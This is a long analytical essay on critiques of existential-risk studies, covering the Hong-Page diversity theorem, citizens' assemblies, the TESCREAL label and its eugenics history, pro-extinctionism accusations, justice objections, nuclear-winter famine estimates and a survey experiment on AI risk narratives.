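Ana is the best individual, but a team of Ana and exact copies of her still averages 75, because every copy gets stuck at 50. Ben and Cal are both worse than Ana, but they get stuck in different places. If they take turns until neither can improve the result, Cal moves from 25 to 50 and Ben from 50 to 75, and together they average 81.25. All three working together always reach 100.

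Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. If the pool of people is large enough, a random team of a suitable size will beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers will all be copies of one person. It needs the following conditions:

- Everyone scores the solutions in the same way, one solution is best and no two tie.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
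- For every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of person performs best on average, and the pool contains unlimited copies of every type.
- Team members take turns until none of them can improve the result.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both Hong and Page's theorem and its use in social science. She pointed out that the theorem fails if two solutions can tie, which Hong and Page had not explicitly ruled out. She argued that once this is fixed, the theorem is close to trivial, and that its result owes more to random selection than to diversity. Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer replied. Singer argued that diversity does explain why the random teams did well in the computer simulations that Hong and Page had also run.

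Romaniega agrees with Thompson and goes further. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large random team always agrees unanimously on the correct answer, which is not how politics works. He also argues that the theorem depends on someone being able to make progress where the others are stuck, and that this is a form of ability. When he replaced the unlimited copies with assumptions he considers more realistic, ability beat diversity. He still counts diversity as one important factor in good decisions.

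Landemore extended the theorem to politics. She argued that because nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking will help with the next problem, including many people is the safest way to get the necessary variety. Inclusive democracies should therefore make better choices, on average, than even a wise few would. Romaniega objects that political problems do not meet the theorem's conditions, and that applying it properly would favour a version of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

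The theorem's most awkward condition for Cremer and Kemp is that everyone scores the solutions in the same way. They want democracy because people disagree about which futures are good, so a theorem that excludes this disagreement cannot show that an assembly will choose the right future. It could at most support including different kinds of people in research on factual questions. A team studying famine after a nuclear war would probably do better with farmers and grain traders as well as climate scientists, but the theorem isn't needed to reach that conclusion.

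### Democracy as a brake

The third reason is that democracies can stop bad ideas from becoming policy. Cremer and Kemp give the example of sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an interstellar future. An expected-value calculation could support this, but they think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would agree, since voters have an obvious interest in rejecting plans that might kill them.

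They also cite historical evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and research linking democracy and women's suffrage with less war. This evidence supports a general preference for democratic government, but it is less reassuring about how democracies treat people outside the electorate. The United States was a democracy when it dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, and a Gallup poll that month found that 85% of Americans approved.

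### What democratising would involve

Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical study of how bad they would be, and have researchers state their moral assumptions openly. They do not want to put scientific facts to a vote, but they would survey people around the world about what they want from the future. They would also have the field recruit from more disciplines and backgrounds. Their most ambitious proposal is that the field's policy recommendations go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of citizens.

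A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Cremer and Kemp point to assemblies on climate change, and France held one of the largest. After the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax, the government set up a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its organisers telephoned randomly generated numbers and selected 150 people who roughly matched the population in sex, age, education, occupation and region. The members met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030.

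They adopted 149 proposals, including compulsory energy renovation of buildings and a new crime of ecocide. President Emmanuel Macron, who had promised to pass their proposals on unfiltered, immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others. In February 2021 the members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. A climate law followed that August, but it defined the offence of ecocide more narrowly than they had asked.

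The members were willing to propose costly measures, which fits Cremer and Kemp's claim that deliberation often makes people more ready to act. But the government had fixed the target in advance, and the science of climate change was well established. Nobody asked the 150 members to judge whether an unprecedented danger was real, or to weigh it against another. An assembly on engineered pandemics would have to do both, and some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish.

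### Objections

Future people cannot vote. If many more people will live after us than are alive now, today's electorate is itself a small and unrepresentative group with power over everyone else. A commenter on Cremer's forum post complained that the paper never mentioned this problem, and the 2024 chapter does not address it either. This omission is serious because self-interest discourages voters only from harming themselves, so they could rationally accept a policy that was safe for fifty years and disastrous afterwards.

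Part of the answer is that many voters care about more than themselves. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) cites strong evidence that people think future individuals deserve moral consideration and a voice in policy. A government can also appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. Living people would still choose that spokesperson, but the founders of existential-risk studies have no mandate from future people either, and nobody knows whether future people would endorse techno-utopian aims.

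The public may also misjudge rare risks. Jehn and colleagues summarise the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument about the "tragedy of the uncommons": people find it hard to take seriously a danger that nobody has experienced, and a vast number of deaths moves them less than the detailed story of one. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many commentators think the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This only partly answers the concern, because the public already argues about both technologies, and a person can worry too much about them while ignoring a pathogen that does not exist yet. Experts have psychological biases too, so the useful comparison, which no assembly has yet provided for a risk of extinction, is between experts alone and citizens who have had time to question them.

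The same forum commenter also complained that the paper covered too much and often gave one or two citations in place of an argument. The commenter's main example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, because the paper includes almost nothing from its supporters. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had meant to list unanswered questions, much as a research agenda does, and that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad. Breadth explains why each point is short, but it does not excuse leaving out the best-known reply to a point. The 2024 chapter still presents the Hong-Page theorem as a demonstration that diversity beats accuracy, without stating the theorem's conditions. These omissions do not undermine the case for giving more people a say, which depends mainly on who bears the risk, but there is much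 less support for the claim that they would also choose more wisely.

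## The TESCREAL label and whether it fits the researchers

Cremer and Kemp criticised a set of ideas and accepted that few writers hold all of them. Gebru and Torres also made claims about people, organisations and where the ideas came from. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, groups seven movements into one family and traces it back to eugenics. It argues that this family drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It names Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill, as well as the founders of several AI companies.

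### Seven movements under one name

The T in TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, and the last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism. The four letters in between stand for less familiar movements. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988, whose members hoped that intelligence, order and lifespans would grow without limit. Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will improve itself so quickly that ordinary human history ends, an event called the singularity. Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better, and has little to do with the philosophical school of the same name.

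The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's 2023 discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the draft had become unmanageable because each person in it needed a long list of affiliations. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it.

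### From eugenics to the race for AGI

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing the TESCREAL ideologies back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by having the "fit" breed more and the "unfit" breed less. Governments adopted the idea, and California sterilised people under eugenic programmes from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. A second wave followed the genetic engineering of the 1970s, which raised the prospect of altering people directly, by their own or their parents' choice, instead of controlling who had children.

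The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves of eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. According to Torres, some first-wave eugenicists wanted to go beyond the best possible human, and modern transhumanists later combined that ambition with new technologies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

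Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper for general readers, lists many of the people and institutions that the ideologies share. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel helped fund it. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, approached Thiel for money after a conference called the Singularity Summit.

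Gebru and Torres also find the same two stories about AGI throughout the bundle. In one, AGI ends disease, ageing and scarcity, and in the other it kills everyone. They argue that both stories serve as reasons to build it, the first because the benefits would be so great and the second because the danger means that only the right people can be trusted with the work. Gebru gives Elon Musk as an example. After Google bought DeepMind, he warned of catastrophe and then helped to found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and within months he founded another AI company, xAI.

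Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but a system meant to do everything has no defined job. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres would prefer AI systems with narrow purposes that can be tested.

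The evidence for ideological influence is strong for the years when DeepMind and OpenAI began, since several founders and early backers said openly that they hoped for superintelligence or feared it. It is weaker for the current AI race, because large companies have ordinary commercial reasons to invest in a widely used product, and Globaia notes that many AI researchers do not know these ideologies at all.

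### Bostrom's email and the argument from origins

Gebru said in the Truthdig discussion that she had expected only loose links to eugenics and was surprised to find direct ones. The best-known evidence is a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom, then a student in his twenties, wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people. He was discussing how bluntly one should speak, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how listeners would hear such a statement.

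Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive. He wrote that he completely repudiated it and did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". Many readers found the apology evasive because he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between racial groups. He later reported that an Oxford investigation had concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

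Besides that email, Globaia describes other messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried that the press might call the movement racist or neo-Nazi. Gebru and Torres point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and that society will suffer for it. Bostrom thought that genetic change was far too slow to matter before new technology made the question irrelevant, and the idea has almost no influence on the rest of the paper.

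Cremer reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford had tested a score for people's expected value to the movement, called PELTIV, which was based partly on IQ. A person with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people with an IQ above 120 could earn any. This is better evidence about the movement's recent culture than an email from 1996, but one organisation's trial does not show how many effective altruists would have approved of the score.

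Critics reply that the argument from eugenics commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an idea because of where it came from. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers of every political view still use his methods. Likewise, Huxley's membership of a eugenics society cannot show that it is wrong to want a longer life or to fear an engineered pandemic.

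Torres and Gebru answer that the old attitudes persist. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres said that racism, ableism and classism "pop up everywhere" in the community once you look for them, and gave the example of leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ. If that is right, the argument doesn't commit the fallacy, because it concerns what people believe today. But it then needs evidence of how common these attitudes are today, which quotations from prominent members cannot provide.

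Whether the label fits also depends largely on how broadly one uses the word "eugenics". Torres applies it to transhumanism as a whole, in the form of "liberal eugenics", which leaves decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. But most philosophers in the 2020 survey thought human genetic engineering permissible, so if supporting voluntary enhancement makes someone a eugenicist, the term covers most of them too and hardly distinguishes the bundle. Torres argues that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, for instance if parents had little real choice once everyone else enhanced their children. That is a serious policy concern, but it applies to any supporter of enhancement, longtermist or not.

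### Is the bundle a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh made the best-known attack on the label in 2023. They wrote that the critics imagine a toxic, reactionary bundle promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and that such thinking is typical of conspiracy theories. They called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments" because it lets people treat a complicated set of movements as one thing.

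Hughes and Sennesh also write as left-wing transhumanists. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes argued that democratic governments should make enhancement technologies safe and then available to everyone. On the podcast Bungacast (2025), the two discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what could replace it. Their politics are a counterexample to part of the thesis, since they share the hope of overcoming biological limits but oppose the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres criticise.

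The charge of conspiracy thinking is mostly unfair, though. A conspiracy theory alleges secret coordination, while Gebru and Torres rely largely on published manifestos, public grants and conference programmes. Gebru says she uses a single acronym because these people "all go to the same conferences" and take part in one another's movements. Torres sometimes comes closer to what Hughes and Sennesh complain about. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, attributed the wide coverage of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people. Coordinated publicity is common and need not be sinister, but using the label here implies a shared purpose that Torres would have to demonstrate.

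Torres can also reply from experience. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) reports being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and believing what the critique describes. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres gave three reasons for leaving. One was reading scholars who were not white men and who made the techno-utopian vision look impoverished. Another was finding the population ethics arguments behind longtermism weaker than expected. The last was the history of utopian movements that became violent: if the goal is a perfect and enormous future, and the end justifies the means, it is hard to say which means are ruled out.

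Torres's ten years inside the movement are good evidence that its members held and discussed certain beliefs, but weaker evidence about members Torres did not know or people who joined after 2019, when the public audience for AI risk grew very quickly.

Cosmism fits the bundle least well. Hardly anyone in existential-risk studies uses the word for their own views, and even some people who think the other six movements belong together find its inclusion forced. Torres replies that the C refers to Goertzel's modern version, which is "transhumanism on steroids", and not to the Russian cosmists of the nineteenth century. Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until she read the first book on AGI, which convinced her that Goertzel wanted to create successors to humanity. This is a good reason to include Goertzel in a history of AGI, but a poor one for treating cosmism as a movement on the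 scale of effective altruism. Goertzel also wrote a long critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because he thought its fears exaggerated.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Torres objects to Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in extinction risk can outweigh many certain deaths, and to an essay in which Yudkowsky preferred one person being tortured for fifty years to an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that analytic moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, so Torres may really be objecting to a whole way of doing ethics. Torres's own account gives this reply some support, because it puts the wish to maximise value at the centre of the bundle, although Torres concedes that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

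*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) is more conciliatory. It distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, much as people can agree that justice matters while disagreeing about what is just. On this account, the ideas that Gebru and Torres criticise belong to one conception of AI safety, and critics could develop a better one without condemning the whole subject.

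### The charge of "pro-extinctionism"

Since 2025 Torres has used the label mainly to make a different accusation, that many people who warn of human extinction are content for the human species to disappear. The accusation depends on a distinction Torres drew in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors, such as genetically altered humans or intelligent machines. If digital minds replaced people over several centuries, that would be terminal but not final extinction, and Torres thinks that most of the public would regard it as the end of humanity.

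*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Torres defines a pro-extinctionist as someone who wants at least terminal extinction. The philosopher Derek Shiller is a clear example, since he has argued that "we should engineer our extinction" to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Torres calls people who do not mind either way "extinction neutralists", and places nearly all TESCREALists between pro-extinctionism and neutralism.

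Ord is one of Torres's examples of a neutralist. He wrote in *The Precipice* that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres admits that Ord nowhere says that our species should die out, but argues that neutralism and pro-extinctionism would have the same result in practice, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources that humans consume. Ord could reject this prediction about how posthumans would behave, or could want strong protections for anyone who chose to remain human, so the prediction is not evidence of what he wants.

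The evidence about Yudkowsky is stronger. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he does not mind being replaced by a better organism, but is "concerned that the organism won't be better." He also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence, but immediately added that humanity does not face this choice. Another remark, about clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, is more ambiguous than Torres allows, because Yudkowsky may have meant that people would live elsewhere.

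So Yudkowsky accepts that replacing humans could be good under some conditions, which an ordinary reader of his warnings might not guess. This does not mean he is working towards it. Someone can think it would be right to give up their life to save a thousand strangers and still sincerely want to live.

In September 2026, Torres extended the accusation to a whole field, calling the ultimate aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" broadly pro-extinctionist. The argument relies on Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as any outcome in which the posthuman future never arrives. If "aligned" AI is AI that doesn't cause such a catastrophe, then it has to bring about the posthuman future. This conclusion follows only for researchers who use that definition, not for an engineer who uses "alignment" to mean simply that an AI system obeys its operators and doesn't kill anyone.

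Torres now calls the word TESCREAL "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". The label has spread well beyond its origins. The socialist magazine Jacobin (2025) applied Torres's account to Musk and Thiel. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, presented the movement to Catholic readers as a new religion that imitates their own. *Whose Safety?* (2026) drew on Gebru and Torres to argue that AI safety leaves out black people. Torres (2026), in *Humor and Dread*, announced plans to found an anti-TESCREAL institute with about fifteen academics and activists, and said that a finished book on the movement was due out in 2028.

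### Can one label cover both sides of the race?

The accusation is also an answer to the complaint that it seems odd to put Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in the same ideology as companies such as OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, by force if necessary, while the companies are trying to build it.

Torres replies that both sides imagine people becoming digital, settling space and living for ever, but differ over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, stated in 2024 that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) found the same attitude in the rationalist writer Scott Alexander, who wrote that a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an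 early grave".

These quotations support the claim about the destination, at least for the people who wrote them. But the label covers both people who would close the AI laboratories and people who run them, so it can't be used to predict what either group will do. For anybody who has to decide what to do about AI this decade, their disagreement matters more than the destination they share.

Fear of superintelligence isn't a reliable sign of the ideology either. Gebru said the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had not belonged to the bundle before they began to warn of extinction, and she attributed the change to the influence of people who did. In Truthdig, Torres, who rejects every part of the bundle, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Unlike them, Torres thinks no superintelligence could be controlled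 for long, and so wants a permanent ban.

### Common history, common membership, common belief

Much of the dispute arises because the TESCREAL label combines three claims that need different evidence: that the movements have a common history, that the same people belong to them, and that their members believe the same things.

The historical claim is sound for the first letters of the acronym. Extropianism was a form of transhumanism, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Effective altruism began separately in campaigns against global poverty and became closely connected with the others later. The claim about membership is sound for a core of influential people but less so for the wider field, where many papers now cover subjects such as food supply and climate change.

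Whether the researchers share the same beliefs has to be checked person by person. The table compares what seven well-known researchers have written on four points. Besides works already discussed, it draws on Rees's *On the Future* (2018) and two papers by Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The papers cover risky technologies (2014) and the ethics of outer space (2016). Totalism here means total utilitarianism or a view close to it. A blank means the works consulted take no clear position.

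| Researcher | Favours posthuman successors? | Holds a totalist ethics? | Wants space settlement? | Wants superintelligence built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Ruling out a change in human nature for good "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe" | Worked out in 2003 what utilitarians should do, without calling himself one | Yes; counts delay as a loss of potential lives | Yes, once it can be made safe |
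| Yudkowsky | Yes; hopes for "a glorious transhumanist future" | Adds up tiny harms across people, which is only part of totalism | Yes; wants to "fill the stars with fun and wonder" | Eventually; wants a halt now |
| Ord | Probably; expects our full potential to take us "beyond the humanity of today" | Argues partly from duties to the past and from virtue | Sympathetic; describes it at length as part of humanity's potential | |
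| MacAskill | Counts digital minds among possible future people | Starts from total utilitarianism with Greaves, then argues that the case survives without it | Wants good rules first, since the first division of space might last | |
| Rees | For space pioneers; wishes them "good luck" in re-engineering their descendants | | For a few adventurers; calls escape from Earth's problems "a dangerous delusion" | Expects electronic minds to outlast biological ones, without urging anyone to build them |
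| Baum | | Writes as a consequentialist | Yes, if good outcomes count equally wherever they happen | Undecided; sees great benefits and a chance of catastrophe |
| Kemp | Objects, with Cremer, to building this hope into the field's definitions | Objects, with Cremer, to letting it decide for everyone | | Denies, with Cremer, that dangerous technologies are unstoppable |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres discuss most, fit the description best. Ord and MacAskill fit part of it. Rees looks forward to posthumans in space, but he came to existential risk from astronomy and arms control and has never been a leading figure in any of the seven movements. Baum's interest in space follows from consequentialism and does not depend on transhumanism. Kemp has spent much of his career criticising these ideas.

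Nobody in the table plainly endorses totalism in these works, although the largest numbers in the founding case depend on it. A writer can rely on totalist reasoning without accepting the name, as Bostrom does in his calculations. The seven prominent authors are not a random sample, and a different selection could make the label seem to fit better or worse.

Surveys are a better guide to the movements' ordinary members, at least for effective altruism. In a 2019 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, about four in five effective altruists who answered identified with consequentialism, most of them with utilitarianism. Fewer than a third of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 leaned toward consequentialism. Effective altruists therefore have unusual moral views, as the critics say. But the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and a utilitarian need not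 be a total utilitarian, a transhumanist or a supporter of building AGI.

There is much less evidence about the ethical views of existential-risk researchers, because surveys of them have usually covered probabilities and not ethics. At the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, for example, participants gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their answers show how worried they were but not why, since someone concerned about 10⁵² future lives could give the same figure as someone concerned about their two grandchildren.

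## Present injustice and whose survival is protected

Justice critics worry more about how existential-risk researchers' priorities would harm people who are poor, ill or oppressed today than about what the researchers privately believe. They often begin with two passages from 2013, one by the philosopher Nick Beckstead and one by Bostrom.

### Two passages from 2013

In his doctoral thesis, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect the coming millions of years. Curing a child's blindness, for example, helps the child, but it also frees the parents' time and gives the economy a more productive worker, and these "ripple effects" may continue for generations. Because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive, it seemed plausible to Beckstead that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more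 important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

Other things are usually far from equal, because saving a life costs much more in a rich country. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000, while American regulators will approve safety rules that cost $10 million for each death they prevent. The ripple effects of saving an American life would have to be about 2,500 times larger to make up the difference. Beckstead was one of the first American members of Giving What We Can, and as a student he gave a tenth of his stipend to global poverty charities.

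But in some real decisions the costs are nearly equal. A vaccine dose costs about the same in any country, so in a pandemic a health agency that followed this reasoning would supply rich countries first. Rich countries did get most of the early Covid vaccines, though for other reasons, and many people thought it a scandal.

The reasoning also has a weakness unrelated to justice. Beckstead distinguished between speeding up the world's development and changing its direction. Extra innovation and output mostly speed up development, and Bostrom had argued in 2003 that speed matters far less than safety. Some innovations, for instance in biotechnology, also make a catastrophe more likely. Just before the passage, Beckstead admitted that nobody knows how far, or how positively, ordinary good deeds affect the distant future. He also set aside issues of justice and special obligation because he was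 asking only which outcomes would be best. His critics object to this because they see deciding whose life to save as a question of justice from the start.

In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom wrote that unrestricted altruism is too rare to fritter away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" if reducing existential risk would do vastly more good. He named no projects, and he was discussing charity with no fixed purpose, not government aid. But his calculations imply that almost anything done for the present generation, including distributing bednets, is suboptimal, so the critics read him correctly when they apply the phrase to work against poverty.

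Bostrom has since returned to the interests of living people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose.

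Justice critics can answer that the simple model gives everybody the same 1,400 years, as if new treatments reached everybody at once. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them did not get them until well into the following decade, and millions died. The poor would also bear a risk that a few companies and governments had chosen for them.

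### Three complaints

Torres made the best-known use of such passages in two 2021 essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial and that Beckstead's reasoning could support white supremacy, in the academic sense of practices that keep white people at an advantage whether or not anyone intends it.

Defenders objected to how Torres quoted Bostrom. Torres cited a line in which Bostrom called a recoverable disaster "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but left out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggested that we might view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answered one of these defenders, Avital Balwit, by reproducing Balwit's whole article with comments inserted, and noted that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran.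 That affiliation is a reason to read Balwit carefully. The missing sentence does make Bostrom sound less callous, but it doesn't change how he ranked the two disasters.

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, warned in "The Hinge of History" (2021) that viewing current problems through the lens of extinction "can shrink those problems to almost nothing" and could justify almost anything that improved our odds of survival. He had argued for preventing extinction in a 2013 article co-written with Beckstead, so his objection was to making it the overriding concern.

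The critics are making three separate complaints:

- Money and attention go to speculative dangers while people need help now. This is a factual claim about budgets, news coverage and laws.
- People who are suffering now count for too little. This is a moral claim, and it could be right even if no money ever moved.
- The field treats the causes of risk as nobody's responsibility. This is a claim about how researchers explain danger.

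In "The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism" (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that the framework hides the political and economic institutions that harm people today and also produce many of the threats to their future. Nine states own all the nuclear weapons, and most of humanity had no say in building them, yet writers often say that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself in 1945. Describing the danger as a test of humanity's maturity leaves out who created it and who profits from it.

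Crary's objection applies well to Ord's list of probabilities, which is organised by hazard, and to his picture of humanity as a single imprudent person, but badly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who blame particular companies. Some risks, such as asteroid impacts, are no one's fault.

The political theorist Alex McLaughlin thinks the concept of existential risk can be useful to people who care about justice. In "Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice" (2024), he asked why philosophers of climate justice seldom mention it. He thinks this is because many of them work on "ideal" theory, which describes what fairness requires when everybody does their part. If every country cut its emissions fairly, there would be little danger of a climate catastrophe, so the theory leaves that danger out. McLaughlin thinks existential risk should matter in "nonideal" theory, which asks what people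 should do when others refuse to do their part. If the largest polluters rejected a fair treaty but would sign an unfair one that still prevented disaster, a poor country would have to decide how much injustice to accept for safety, and neither a theory of fairness nor an estimate of extinction risk could settle that alone.

### Who would live through a nuclear winter?

A war that killed five billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, whoever they were.

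In a 2022 paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled famine after nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. The researchers put the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
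|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions do, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. Chances of survival also differ greatly between countries. Even after the largest war, Australia and New Zealand could feed their own people, largely on wheat, and the researchers expected refugees from Asia to go there.

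Who would survive a nuclear winter depends on trade as well as wealth. Japan and Britain import much of their food, so they would starve alongside much poorer countries if trade stopped, but could outbid those countries for the remaining food if it continued. A nuclear winter would be a far greater shock than the one in 2008, when the price of rice roughly tripled within months after India, Vietnam and others restricted exports, even though the harvest was good.

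Someone who cared only about the survival of the species could do as well by protecting New Zealand as by feeding Bangladesh, and some researchers have studied which islands would make the best refuges. But the field's research on food without sunlight, for example from seaweed or from sugar made from wood, would be hard to explain if the researchers cared only that somebody survived.

Joe Davidson named this worry in "Extinctiopolitics" (2023). The philosopher Michel Foucault used "biopolitics" to describe how modern states manage the life and health of whole populations, sometimes by letting some people die so that the rest can thrive. Davidson extends the idea from populations to the human species. He argues that existential-risk studies makes an unspoken assumption about which people will carry humanity forward, and he connects this assumption with billionaires' plans to leave the Earth.

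Some very rich people have prepared for their own survival. Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only twelve days there, and later failed to get permission to build a large lodge on a remote site in the South Island. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some form of "apocalypse insurance". Musk wants a self-sustaining city on Mars, partly as a backup for civilisation.

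A private bunker is weak evidence about existential-risk research because it protects one family and hardly changes the chance of extinction. Musk's city is a harder case because, if it worked, it would make extinction less likely while leaving almost everyone now alive as exposed as before. That would be a success under maxipok, but justice critics would ask what the other eight billion people got for the money.

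### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Most of the evidence on diversion from present harms comes from the debate about AI. By 2023 the White House and Downing Street were discussing extinction from AI, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, and the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,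 or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

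| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
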